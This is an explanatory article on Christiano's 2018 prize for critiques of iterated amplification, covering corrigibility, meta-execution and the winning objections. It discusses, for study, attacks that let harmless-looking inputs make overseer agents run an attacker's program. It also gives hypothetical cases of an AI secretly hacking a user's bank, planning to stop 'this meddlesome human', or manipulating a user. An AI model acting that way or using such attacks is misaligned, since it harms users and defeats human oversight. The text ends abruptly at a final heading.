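# Paul Christiano's 2018 prize for probable problems with iterated amplification

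## Iterated amplification and the terms of the prize

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposed method for training AI systems that become more capable than their trainers while still trying to help them. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, developed it in a series of blog posts as his favoured approach to AI alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its users want.

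In early March 2018 Christiano published *Prize for probable problems*, offering at least $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification was doomed. He did not claim to have a solution, and said the plan had "a huge number of possible problems and missing pieces". Because many people favoured it or something like it, he wanted to hear of any dealbreaker as early as possible, so that the plan could be adjusted or abandoned.

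### How the scheme works

A person can train a model by showing it good answers or scoring its answers, but only if they can tell good answers from bad ones. People can't provide this training signal for tasks beyond human ability. Iterated amplification is an attempt to build a training signal for hard tasks from signals for easier ones.

The process starts with a human overseer, H, whose judgement supplies the training signal, and a weak model, A[0], trained to answer simple questions roughly as H would. Each round has two steps. In amplification, H splits a question that is too hard for A[0] into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of A[0] and combines the answers. H and the copies together are slower than A[0] alone, but more capable. In distillation, developers train a new model, A[1], to directly give the answers this team would give, or answers the team approves of. H then works with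 copies of A[1] to train A[2], and so on.

Suppose that H delegates ten questions per task, and that one answer from A[0] takes one unit of work. To decide whether a certain bank failure was a cause of the Great Depression, H might ask one copy when the bank failed, another who had money in it, a third when industrial output began to fall, and seven others further questions. H's answer then rests on ten units of work, plus H's own effort. If A[1] learns to match such answers, H can put ten questions to copies of A[1] in the next round, and the answer rests on 100 units. After six rounds, it rests on a million. H still asks only ten questions per task, and nobody has to run a million copies, because each new model has learned to match on its own the answers that H assembled with copies of the previous model.

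This calculation assumes that distillation loses nothing. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, compares a round to two steps forward and one step back, because the new model is stronger than the old one but much weaker than the team that trained it. If distillation kept only half of each tenfold gain, six rounds would give 15,625 units (5⁶) instead of a million. Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) gives the general condition that a round is worth running only when *a* > *d*, where *a* is the ability that amplification adds to a system and *d* is the ability that distillation takes away.

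Because the team is stronger than the model, it can also check the model's work. Zhu describes random audits in which the model must justify its actions in detail and is heavily penalized for anything subversive. He calls it a common misconception that the plan consists of imitation alone. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), a collection of posts from that October, likewise presents the scheme as a general outline in which researchers can use different algorithms for reward learning, amplification and robustness.

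Christiano compares iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go through self-play, and to its generalised successor AlphaZero. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) explains that AlphaGo Zero learns one function that predicts which move it will end up choosing and another that predicts who will win. To pick a move, it runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by both functions. Training then adjusts the first function to predict the chosen move directly, without the search. A better function makes the next search stronger, which gives the function a better target. In this comparison, the search is the amplification, and training the functions to bypass it is the distillation.

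Christiano himself pointed out the analogy's main limit, which is that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He therefore needed a different way to improve a model, such as letting it "think longer" by delegating. A commenter on the post added that a simulated game of Go has a winner even when both players move at random, which provides a signal that a question-answering system lacks. OpenAI similarly said that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification starts without one for the hard tasks and builds it up from small tasks that people can judge.

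### Why the result had to be competitive

An aligned system that costs far more than a dangerous one may never be used. Christiano therefore wanted the result to be competitive, meaning nearly as capable and cheap as the unaligned AI that the same learning method would produce. Zhu gives the example of an arms race between two countries that know the dangers but refuse to limit the power of their AI, so a safe method helps them only if it is competitive.

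In 2018 Christiano limited this ambition to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. He meant both model-free systems, which learn what to do without planning ahead, and systems like AlphaZero, which search through possible futures. He thought these were the most likely forms of powerful AI in the short term and particularly hard cases for alignment. As a rough test of scope, he left to others any problem that would also arise with a secure human in the AI's place.

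A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* challenged even this narrower goal. The commenter argued that people often solve hard problems through hunches they cannot explain, so H would not know how to split such problems up, whereas a reinforcement learner could develop its own hunches. Christiano replied that AlphaZero faces the same difficulty. It cannot explore an exponentially large tree, so it explores a small part, trains a model to imitate that search, and uses the model to search deeper next time.

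Another commenter worked this through for strings of 0s and 1s, where checking every string of length *d* takes about 2^*d* steps. A distilled model could learn which branches to skip, and the next team could use it to reach longer strings. The objector replied that the model might learn that the first digit of the solution nearly always depends on some simple feature of the problem. The model would have no way to pass this shortcut on to H, and the shortcut would not help with the remaining digits of a longer string. The proposed fix was to also train the model to estimate how likely each partial string is to lead to a solution, so that H could try the promising branches first. This works for kinds of shortcuts that someone has foreseen, and the commenter who proposed it was unsure that it fully answered the objection.

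### Corrigibility, reliability and security

The scheme requires its early models to be corrigible, but not to know what people ultimately value. Christiano uses "corrigible" to mean trying to help the user and keep the user in control, including able to correct the AI. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argues that this leaves room for error, because a model needs only a crude picture of people to predict that they want it to switch off when they press the off button and don't want it to lie to them. He also expects corrigibility to reinforce itself. An agent with a slightly wrong idea of its overseer's preferences still knows that the overseer would want the idea corrected, so it will build successors with a more accurate one. Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction". His hopes for amplification depend on it, because small distortions would otherwise accumulate over many rounds.

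Christiano conceded that a learned habit of corrigibility does not protect against its own breakdown. *Universality and security amplification* distinguishes two kinds of breakdown, using copies of Christiano as the agents. In the first, a copy might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn one day in a million. Because such failures are rare and random, the other copies in a group can outvote the one that fails. If ten copies fail independently at that rate, two of them fail on the same day about once in 22 billion days. Christiano uses "reliability amplification" to mean combining mostly corrigible agents into a more dependable group, which he thought was probably possible.

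Security amplification is the task of combining many agents into a system that is harder to corrupt with a bad input than any one of them. Adding more copies of the same agent is not enough, because a clever argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will persuade the others too.

Delegation makes both tasks pressing, because without some correction in every round, a small initial flaw soon spoils most answers. If each copy of A[0] in the ten-question example behaves incorrigibly on 1% of questions, and one bad reply spoils the whole answer, the team goes wrong about 10% of the time. A model that imitates the team faithfully has the same error rate, and a team of its copies goes wrong about 63% of the time.

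### What Christiano asked for

Entrants had until 20 April 2018 to comment on the announcement with a link to any paper, blog post, code or other evidence that bore on the question. Older work was eligible. Christiano would choose one to three favourites, possibly with help, and divide at least $10,000 among them. "I make no promise that my decisions will be defensible," he wrote. He did not intend the contest to be fair. He had not set out his ideas clearly, so critics might struggle to show what was wrong with them even if the ideas were wrong-headed, and he said that a failure to prove the approach doomed would not show it to be promising. The contest was separate from the broader AI Alignment Prize running at the same time.

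He named six interlocking obstacles that he thought might kill the approach:

1. Some important parts of human thinking may be too big for a model to learn safely from a person, and yet impossible to split up safely. Security amplification might be impossible for a related reason.
2. Amplification may not get around the fundamental problems that interest the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that seeks a theory of how minds reason. In that case it would work only after a much deeper understanding of effective thinking.
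3. Amplification may magnify certain errors, or harmful optimisation, in ways that nobody can easily control or study in advance.
4. Corrigibility may be an incoherent idea, or too hard to learn, or less robust to mistakes than Christiano was counting on, or it may not survive amplification.
5. It may be impossible to guarantee a property such as corrigibility in the worst case, on every input and not merely on typical ones.
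6. Informed oversight may be impossible even if amplification works well. The overseer might fail to understand what a model is doing well enough to judge it, above all when deciding which behaviour would be catastrophic.

The third obstacle can arise from steps that each seem harmless. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of a team that first asks what the user wants and then which behaviour is best according to those values. Together, these questions lead the team to optimise for its own picture of the user's values instead of deferring to the user.

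Christiano already knew of plenty of possible problems, so hearing about one more was of little value to him. He was most excited by tight arguments and by criticism that "plays both sides", in which the critic points out a problem, tries the plausible responses to it, and shows that they fail too. He accepted strange scenarios and hostile adversaries because he hoped for a method that would knowably work under very pessimistic assumptions. He wrote that a convincing argument tries to establish a "universal quantifier" over potential solutions, meaning that it tries to show that all of them fail.

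A commenter asked how anyone could show that a problem had no workaround. Even if a critic defined the problem formally and proved that it had no solution, the commenter argued, somebody else could always propose another definition for which a solution exists. Christiano replied that he had spoken loosely. He wanted an informal argument for the informal conclusion that nobody would find a way around the problem, and he doubted that a mathematical proof would be convincing on its own, for the reason the commenter gave.

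He then listed arguments that had already changed his thinking, noting that none used heavy technical machinery. An earlier comment by the same questioner had ruled out some of his lines of reasoning about security amplification and forced him to lower his goals, although he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form. A post by Jessica Taylor was about Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of making predictions by weighing every computable hypothesis. Reweighting the hypotheses was one hope for making it safe, but Taylor argued that a slight mistake in the weights would lose everything, which made Christiano very sceptical of all fixes of this kind. Further work by Taylor and his own conversations with MIRI researchers made him pessimistic about one technique for making models robust.

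Another commenter asked how much extra cost would make the plan unworkable. Write *C* for the cost of the unaligned AI and *E* for the extra cost of making it aligned. Christiano was aiming for sublinear overhead, in which *E*/*C* falls towards zero as the AI grows more complex. If *E* were the square root of *C*, for instance, an AI that cost a million units would need 0.1% more, and one that cost ten billion would need 0.001% more. Evidence that the overhead was a constant multiple of *C*, such as one or ten times, would make him pessimistic and would qualify for the prize, though he would not call the approach doomed. He would consider it doomed if the overhead grew faster than *C*. This standard was demanding, since even evidence that alignment would double the cost would count as a serious objection.

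He applied a similar standard to capability. He hoped the method would scale indefinitely for any fixed AI design, and he told a commenter that pointing to a clear place where it stopped scaling "definitely counts".

Christiano announced three awards after the deadline, apparently on 8 May 2018. Wei Dai, a regular critic in the comments on Christiano's blog, received $5,000 for a post on the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces and for the discussion around it. Eric Langlois received $3,000 for the first point of a comment in the prize thread, an intuitive argument that security amplification is likely to be harder than it looks. William Saunders received $2,000 for a post explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme. Christiano classed this post as clarification rather than a new observation.

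## Does limiting what each overseer sees make the system secure?

To deal with arguments that would corrupt every copy of an agent, Christiano proposed making sure that no copy ever reads the whole argument. William Saunders explains in his winning post how much this remedy changes the scheme, and Eric Langlois gives a reason in his winning comment to doubt that it works.

### Two kinds of overseer

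In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, posted on 17 April 2018, three days before the deadline, Saunders explains that Christiano's writing can be read as describing two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day for a task, reads as much of it as time allows, and can read whatever the assistants send back. This person mainly needs to be trying to help. A low-bandwidth overseer may only see inputs from a set small enough for a team to check in advance. This limit applies to both the original question and the assistants' replies, so anything larger passes from copy to copy without being read.

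Christiano favoured low bandwidth because corruption can spread through a high-bandwidth system. One copy might go wrong by chance, or after reading a threat or a misleading philosophical argument in the input, and then pass the corruption on in its replies.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ inputs contained no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. The smaller number reflects what a team could test. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about two million a year. If they searched deliberately for attacks, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by random sampling. Saunders calculated that a set of 10⁸ inputs allows about ten words of typical English, six pixels of a greyscale image or five arbitrary letters, while 10³⁰ allows about 38 words, 24 pixels or 20 letters. Christiano did not know where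 between these sizes attacks would begin to appear, so he could not say whether an overseer could safely read one ordinary sentence.

If the list of inputs is this short, someone could record the overseer's response to each one and replace the overseer with a lookup table. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that consulting such a table enough times could accomplish a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could do it. A live person has a small advantage over the table, such as recognising a typo, but can notice little in ten words.

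Many of the scheme's attractions belong to the high-bandwidth version. Its overseers would use common sense and produce solutions that other people can follow. Developers could build some version of it straight away, without first solving the problems in decision theory that occupied MIRI, since a competent person can often decide well without such a theory. The designers of a lookup table cannot rely on this judgement, so they must work out in advance how to split tasks up safely, exactly what corrigibility means, and how to answer philosophical questions in explicit steps. They also lose the unspoken knowledge that people bring to a whole task.

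Saunders warned against double counting. Someone might find the plan plausible while picturing the high-bandwidth version, then treat Christiano's confidence as further evidence, even though he was most confident in the low-bandwidth version. Saunders came away "more nervous" about whether the approach would work. Christiano was right to class the post as clarification, since it does not show that either version fails, but it removes a reason for optimism that many readers had probably relied on.

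Saunders still saw value in work on high-bandwidth oversight. It might serve as a stopgap for limited tasks. It could also reveal tasks that low-bandwidth oversight can't handle, since people who cannot split a task into 15-minute pieces certainly cannot split it into ten-word pieces. Christiano also thought that other techniques might make the final trained model safe even if its overseer was not.

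Commenters on the post discussed combining the two versions by having a high-bandwidth system design the low-bandwidth overseer and then stop. If an attack was likely in a delegation tree of size 10²⁰ but not in one of size 10¹⁵, the smaller tree might finish the design before an attack occurred. A sceptic replied that a corrupted tree could hide the malicious input inside its design and so corrupt the people who checked it.

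### How meta-execution splits an input

Meta-execution was Christiano's proposal for answering questions without showing any agent the whole input. Agents exchange messages made up of a short text and pointers to other messages or agents. An agent might receive "does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" without seeing what the letters stand for. It can open a pointer, create a new agent, send a message and read the reply, or finish by answering whoever asked. Agents can write new messages but not change existing ones. Each has a limited budget of operations and must hand over part of it whenever it consults another agent.

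Christiano imagined an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one agent learns only that the input is a list of words, other agents each see one word and answer questions about it, and still others assemble the meaning from those answers. No agent needs to see the phrase. An attacker would have to get the agents to compose it themselves, even though they randomly vary their wording. Christiano thought images could work in a similar way. Agents could recognise a cat by its pointed ears, the ears by lines that meet at 60 degrees, and the lines by single pixels.

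He also gave a general argument that splitting questions helps. Suppose a person generates varied questions at random, without trying to cause harm, and let μ(*Q*) be the probability that question *Q* comes up. The complexity of *Q*, in bits, is *k*(*Q*) = −log₂ μ(*Q*). Let *k*ᴬ be the complexity of the simplest question that works as an attack on one agent. If the agents can break every question with complexity *k*ᴬ or higher into pieces below *k*ᴬ, no agent sees an attack.

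Whether the pieces are simpler depends on how much they reveal about the original question. In Christiano's model, the person spends half the time picking a random question and then one of its *N* subquestions. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or from one about the effects of the Spanish flu, so both add to its probability. If *N* is 16, a subquestion has at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it. It is therefore more probable, and so simpler, than any of those questions that contributes less than 1/32 of the total. For the pieces to be simpler, each split has to discard about five bits of information about the original question, since 2⁵ = 32.

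Christiano was sure this was not the right definition of complexity and expected to find a better one. The argument also covers only attacks on individual agents. It relies on the assumption that a group behaves well if every member does, which Langlois objected to.

### Harmless parts that run a harmful program

In his comment on *Prize for probable problems*, Langlois points out that meta-execution is Turing complete, so a suitable arrangement of agents can carry out any computation a computer can. One pointer could hold the contents of the computer's memory and another the current position in it. Christiano had likened his design to Lisp, a general-purpose programming language.

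In a toy example, an input contains the digits 1011, which is 11 in binary, and a sheet of rules. Each agent sees one digit and the word "carry", which describes the current state, and looks up the matching rule. If the digit is 1, the agent writes 0 and passes "carry" to the agent on its left. If the digit is 0, it writes 1 and the process stops. Starting from the right, the first two agents turn 1 into 0 and the third turns 0 into 1. The digits now read 1100, or 12, so the agents have added one without any of them knowing that they are doing arithmetic.

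If an attacker changes the second rule so that an agent who sees 0 writes 0 and stops, the result is 1000, or 8, and again every agent has followed an innocuous instruction. These agents can receive only a handful of inputs, so a team could check them all and find nothing wrong. With more states and a longer sheet of rules, the same kind of agent could run any program the attacker wrote, up to the limit of its budget.

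Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, an attack in which the intruder adds no new code but chains together fragments of a legitimate program. An intruder who partly controls the order in which the fragments run can often make them compute anything. In meta-execution, the agents' ordinary ways of handling messages would serve as the fragments.

He suspected that any agent useful for general questions would be Turing complete, because computer systems often become Turing complete by accident. The essay *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* supports him, arguing that the property will "almost inevitably pop up unless actively prevented". It also notes that finding the property often takes considerable ingenuity, but that difficulty offers little protection to a scheme meant to withstand adversaries cleverer than people.

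Langlois acknowledged that a framework's ability to run any program does not mean a particular trained agent will run whatever program it is given. For example, the agent might learn never to treat text in a document as rules to follow.

Security amplification aims to make inputs that cause bad behavior harder to find, though one could still exist without anyone ever finding it. Christiano measured security by this difficulty and wanted each round to multiply it. If each round doubled it, 30 rounds would make such an input about a billion times harder to find.

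The objection is serious if the same attack keeps working in every round, because adding rounds then doesn't make it harder to find. Christiano had worried about one such case, an argument that convinces its readers, still convinces them when they examine how they evaluated it, and so on without end. An input that the agents carry out as a program could be another, because it exploits how they combine their work, and splitting the work more finely may not change that. Langlois did not construct such an input, so his comment gives a reason to doubt security amplification but does not show that it is impossible.

 

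Langlois credits Saunders with adding that designers may have to accept that their agents are Turing complete and hope that malicious inputs are rare or hard to find. But agents who see very little are also worse at noticing an attack. In the toy example, someone who saw the original number, the rules and the result could tell that 11 plus one is not 8, while an agent who sees a single digit cannot. The most damaging part of the critique is that limiting what each agent sees may protect the agents but weaken the system as a whole.

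Christiano later added a note to his 2016 proposal for security amplification, saying that the basic approach is still plausible, "but it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". Meta-execution is the method that Langlois criticised. Christiano gave no date or reason, so it is unclear whether Langlois's argument prompted the note.

### Questions that nobody can sample in advance

A commenter in the prize thread explained that small inputs were also meant to keep the questions a model receives in use similar to those it received in training. Without a limit, later models would have to handle far more information than any human trainer had, and that information would be produced in stranger circumstances.

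One contest entry argued that the questions would drift anyway. It assumed that each model passes questions it cannot handle down to the previous model, and eventually to the human, so each model must recognise which questions lie outside its training. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that model *i* answers a question it should have passed down. If *p*ᵢ is 2% at every level, a chain of 20 models has about a one-in-three chance of at least one such mistake. The risk stays bounded as the chain grows only if the sum of log(1 − *p*ᵢ) converges. It would converge if the error rate halved at each level, from 2% to 1% to 0.5% and so on, and the total risk would then stay below 4%. But developers would have to train early models to recognise questions that arise only many rounds later, before they can collect examples of them.

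Christiano replied that the entry had the mechanism slightly wrong, because models would mainly break unfamiliar questions into familiar pieces rather than hand them to a weaker but more robust model. He agreed that the scheme needs a guarantee about questions that nobody can sample. He thought the guarantee could be fairly narrow, because a model can guess wrongly about what the user wants as long as it treats the guess as provisional and does nothing irreversible. He was optimistic that a smarter overseer could recognise the dangerous mistakes and that a model could learn to avoid them, but he wrote, "This might well be the diciest part of the scheme."

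### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised a related objection in March 2018 that applies even without an attacker. He pointed out that moral people could operate the parts of a computer by following rules about symbols. If none of them understood what the computer was calculating, their good intentions would have no effect on the result. He called such an organisation a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who doesn't understand Chinese but produces replies in it by following rules.

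Yudkowsky's test case was a group of agents who each live for one day, start with only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a calculus-based method of training neural networks, unless they were running a program they did not understand.

Christiano agreed that aligned parts do not guarantee an aligned whole. He based his hope on the claim that misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures in the system". He wanted to start with weak agents that were free of harmful optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He conceded that aligned agents could still carry out unaligned optimisation together, which would put the scheme "back to square one". He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can split up difficult thinking in this way, and he proposed to settle it with experiments on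 simple tasks.

This answer deals better with Yudkowsky's case than with Langlois's. If the designers keep every part of the system from searching for ways to cause harm, a harmful program can arise inside it only by accident, but an outside attacker can still do that searching. In a later discussion, a commenter described how a rival AI might look for a message that seems harmless but leads the agents to produce a harmful question themselves.

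### What became of security amplification

The idea gradually dropped out of discussion. A reader of Christiano's original proposal later searched the forum LessWrong and found only one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in the previous three years. The reader asked whether people no longer thought the problem was important or had run out of ideas. The only reply compared such approaches to a bureaucracy, which might not behave well even if every agent in it did.

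A lack of worked examples probably contributed. One commenter under Saunders's post wrote that people "desperately" needed detailed examples of meta-execution, but that Christiano seemed too busy to write them. Another participant in the wider debate doubted that a low-bandwidth overseer could be competitive and preferred filtering out strange inputs.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, considers alignment schemes that use helper models to train or check a main system, and warns that these schemes will fail if the main system exploits the helpers. It subjectively rates this risk as high for reinforcement learning from a learned model of human preferences and medium for iterated amplification based on imitation, where the main system would be very able to exploit its helpers but would have little incentive to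 do so. Training by imitation may therefore remove one source of attacks without restricting what an overseer sees, but it does not protect against a malicious document from outside.

Christiano had expected meta-execution to be easy to test with people. Experimenters could pick a simple idea and see whether a group could make decisions without any member encountering it, even when the inputs were designed to expose them to it. With language models, researchers could hide a malicious instruction in a document and compare how often it takes effect when one agent reads the whole document and when many agents each read a piece. To test Langlois's objection as well, they would need to include attacks in which every piece looks harmless on its own. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether splitting an input this way limits the spread of malicious instructions.

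## Can corrigibility be learned in small pieces?

Wei Dai (2018) argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that showing an overseer only small pieces of a task may protect the overseer from attacks, but may also keep the overseer from using what a person knows about being helpful. The post won the largest award, although Wei Dai had not entered the contest. Christiano asked in the comments whether he could count it as a submission, and Wei Dai agreed.

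### Knowledge that only whole tasks bring out

The argument starts from Christiano's example of a skilled translator, who cannot write down everything that goes into a translation. Much of the knowledge sits in connections in the brain that formed through exposure to whole sentences, and only whole sentences in context bring it out. A translator who sees one phrase at a time therefore loses part of the skill. Christiano accepted this loss and proposed to break tasks down anyway. He described the result as an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

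Wei Dai argued that the same may hold for corrigibility. When he tried to observe himself being corrigible, he found that he builds a picture of the user from all the available information and from what he knows about people in general. He uses it to work out what a request means, then looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. He could not say exactly how he does any of this, and an overseer who sees ten words at a time would have to work without most of it. Such an overseer would take requests too literally, often without realising it, because even noticing that a sentence has two meanings takes a good grasp of the language.

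Larger pieces would let the overseer use this knowledge, but they would also let in the threats and misleading arguments that Christiano wanted to exclude. A sufficiently amplified AI might instead learn how to be helpful from texts, recordings and people's answers to its questions. Wei Dai saw two problems with this. If the overseer contributes only the ability to follow literal instructions, amplification has no clear advantage over ordinary machine learning from the same sources. The AI would also face the same dilemma with the people it questions as with the overseer. Long exchanges could corrupt them, and the AI would then learn a corrupted idea of helpfulness, while short exchanges would leave out much of what it needs. Dai could see no safe way for an AI to learn corrigibility.

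### The AI that hacks a bank

In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make some money. The AI secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would consider this wrong. He thought such mistakes would be hard to avoid if the AI could not learn most of what its overseer knows about language and people.

Christiano called the hack a failure of competence rather than incorrigibility, and said a competent agent would probably avoid it. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew the user would otherwise correct it, or if it weakened the usual ways of keeping people informed. An AI has to do such things actively, so he thought researchers had a much better chance of preventing them than of preventing every misunderstanding.

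Under Christiano's plan, researchers would first build a system that reliably avoids incorrigible behaviour. They would then determine whether, and in what sense, this creates the self-correcting "basin of attraction" he was counting on. Finally, they would make the system competent enough to be inside the basin. He thought a hacked bank was not nearly severe enough to push a system out of the basin. He accepted that Wei Dai's concerns were relevant to the plan, mostly to whether the system would be competent enough.

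Saunders, by contrast, called the hack a failure of intent, because the AI had formed a rough model of the user's morals and optimised it too hard instead of asking. His example of a failure of competence was an AI that underestimates the police when its user has no objection to the hack but does not want to go to jail. The difference matters because Saunders understood that the scheme was meant to ensure good intent on every input but competence only on average. If he classified the hack correctly, the scheme must guarantee that it is prevented.

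Alex Zhu worried about honest mistakes that nobody can undo. He argued that an AI without the user's concepts cannot reliably tell which actions are serious enough to check first. He compared such an AI to a new chief executive who does not share the founder's unspoken sense of what the company is for. Christiano expected catastrophic mistakes of this kind to be rare. He wrote that an AI may need great sophistication to judge a permanent, binding agreement, but not to see that the agreement is a big deal. A commenter replied that nobody knew whether reasoning in small pieces works equally well in every area, so the resulting AI could be brilliant at some things and foolish at others.

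### Asking a safer question

Christiano had warned against a team asking what the user wants and then which behaviour is best according to those values. Saunders asked what the team should do instead. Christiano suggested that it ask what it should do given that these values are only its best guess.

Suppose an AI is 80% sure that the user would approve of a plan. The plan is worth 10 points if the user approves and −50 if not, and checking with the user first subtracts 1 point. An AI that treats its guess as certain expects 10 points from going ahead and 9 from checking, so it goes ahead. An AI that accounts for the 20% chance that it is wrong expects −2 points from going ahead (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50) and 7 from checking (0.8 × 10 − 1), so it checks.

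Christiano thought that allowing for uncertainty was not enough. An AI working backwards from a goal might arrive at the step of making sure that "this meddlesome human" cannot stop it, and it has to recognise that step as bad. The team should therefore ask for the fastest corrigible way to make the user some toast, or for a method together with its drawbacks, and never just for the fastest way. He expected this to take a larger tree of questions for the same performance, and was not sure a team could do all its optimisation this way.

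He also admitted that he did not know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. Designers of the low-bandwidth version would have to settle this in advance.

### Splitting up a sentence

Saunders suggested that preparation could make up for some of the missing judgement. Experts could take as long as they liked to write a manual for overseers, train them in AI safety and test them with questions designed to cause mistakes. Wei Dai replied that people who followed such a manual on tiny inputs would be "human transistors", carrying out an algorithm that a computer could run directly.

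Christiano saw two remaining advantages. If the algorithm were exponentially slow, amplification could make it competitive. People can also express far more than hand-written code can, even when they read only small inputs. He thought there was about a 50% chance that an algorithm would serve as the starting point, assuming that iterated amplification worked at all.

To see how splitting would work, Wei Dai supplied a subtly ambiguous sentence about undisciplined children who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano's team would cut the sentence in two at each of the 19 points between its 20 words. It would ask for the plausible meanings of each half, then ask which combinations make sense, and treat each half in the same way. Christiano's sketch of this process produced one of the two readings, but he was not sure the method could find the other without searching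 a very large database or deliberately trying out nearby meanings. One difficult sentence is weak evidence, but it illustrates how much work it can take to recover from fragments what a reader might notice in the whole.

A neural network can also learn to translate from pairs of sentences without learning any linguistics. A team that splits sentences up needs explicit linguistics, which may be harder for a model to learn than translation. In another example from the discussion, a model might learn to predict a property of a molecule from measurements, while a team that breaks the problem down might have to simulate quantum mechanics. Christiano agreed that the scheme fails if the subtasks are much harder to learn than the task, but said the team could use whatever pattern lets an ordinary model make the prediction, even an unexplained one. He added that researchers would then need a separate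 argument that the pattern was safe.

A commenter on *Prize for probable problems* raised the same issue, objecting that people cannot explain their hunches. Christiano agreed that creative insight and translation were the same case. Because he aimed only to match reinforcement learning, he set aside the extra ability a system might gain by copying human experts. He argued that people can be a useful but dangerous source of data, and that developers would have to deal with that danger separately, as they would with a message from aliens.

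The commenter asked whether this was "cheating", since competitors could use iterated amplification with larger pieces. On this view, the scheme could be aligned or achieve the best performance, but not both. The objection has become stronger since 2018, because leading AI systems now learn from enormous amounts of human writing before reinforcement learning.

### Where Wei Dai and Christiano ended

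Late in the discussion, Wei Dai realised that he had "seriously misunderstood" what Christiano meant by corrigible. He had thought the word required a nearly human ability to understand the user and detect ambiguity, partly because Christiano's post *Corrigibility* includes helping users to clarify their preferences. Christiano meant that the AI helps as well as it can, whatever its level of ability. Wei Dai added a note at the top of his own post saying he had used the word differently. Christiano accepted that his writing had been unclear. He called Wei Dai's post a reasonable response to what he had published and "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his current best guess about how amplification could work.

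Christiano conceded that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities. He still hoped to find a core that would stay free of incorrigible optimisation and get better at understanding users with each round of amplification. Wei Dai still doubted that its understanding would improve soon enough. He argued that until an AI understands people about as well as a typical person does, it must either refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. The approach might therefore be unsafe or of little use when AI first reaches human level. Christiano replied that understanding the user is only one of many things that make an assistant safe, and that a human-level model might not be worse than people at understanding users.

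Wei Dai still had doubts in 2025. Under *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, his list of attempts to make neglected AI risks easier for others to see, he wrote that Christiano had acknowledged some of the problems and attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work". By then he mainly wanted to stop company leaders, officials and voters from allowing the deployment of very powerful AI while unaware of such problems.

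### Values, behaviour and drift

Two other entrants doubted that corrigibility could serve the purpose Christiano intended. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) argued that a strong form of corrigibility requires a full account of human values, and adds little once an AI has one. He imagined a valet whose ageing billionaire employer wants to look through the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire will not have time to see every photograph, so the valet's selection can influence the will. A representative selection seems fair, but the billionaire may claim to care only about kindness when the valet knows that he also values flattery, or he may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime. It is then unclear which version of him the valet should keep in control.

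Armstrong thought that a list of forbidden methods, such as tricks and threats, would not help, because an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation would not need those methods.

Christiano replied that a user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it answers that it wants to change the user's beliefs, the user can tell it to stop. If it conceals this, further questions will reveal inconsistencies unless it constructs "an elaborate web of lies". He hoped to base a definition on the contrast between honest answers and such elaborate lies, because there is little middle ground. Armstrong thought this was better than the versions he had seen, but noted that true answers can mislead too. An AI manipulating the billionaire could truthfully say that its instructions were to help him write his will.

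Wei Dai described how an honest AI with a slightly biased understanding of moral philosophy could persuade the user of something wrong without manipulation, by openly offering its arguments. If the AI then defers to the user's new values, nothing corrects either of them. Christiano agreed that the basin of attraction has to follow the current user. He regarded protection against this drift as a separate, lower-priority problem, and the two agreed that people should list it explicitly. Corrigibility might therefore rule out deliberate manipulation without a full theory of values, as Christiano hoped, but it would not ensure that honest help leaves people with values they would endorse on reflection.

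Luca Rade's entry in the *Prize for probable problems* thread accepted nearly all of Christiano's assumptions, including flawless human overseers and a solution to informed oversight, but still predicted failure. The model is trained on the overseer's behaviour without access to the memories behind it. Rade argued that it would therefore learn to behave corrigibly without learning the concept of corrigibility, and that the behaviour might not last if circumstances changed drastically. He also argued that errors too small for other copies to notice would build up from round to round. Voting among copies would not remove these errors, because it would keep the copies close to their current behaviour even after that behaviour had drifted.

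Rade compared this to a random walk. If each round moves the model one unit in a random direction, it will typically be about 10 units from its starting point after 100 rounds (√100). Christiano's basin of attraction would counteract the drift. If each round also removed 10% of the accumulated error, the typical distance would level off at about 2.3 units (1/√(1 − 0.9²)). The disagreement depends on whether a model that has drifted can still detect that it needs correction. Rade argued that it might not, because it has only its own altered idea of corrigibility to check against, but he did not show that small errors would destroy this ability.

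### What followed

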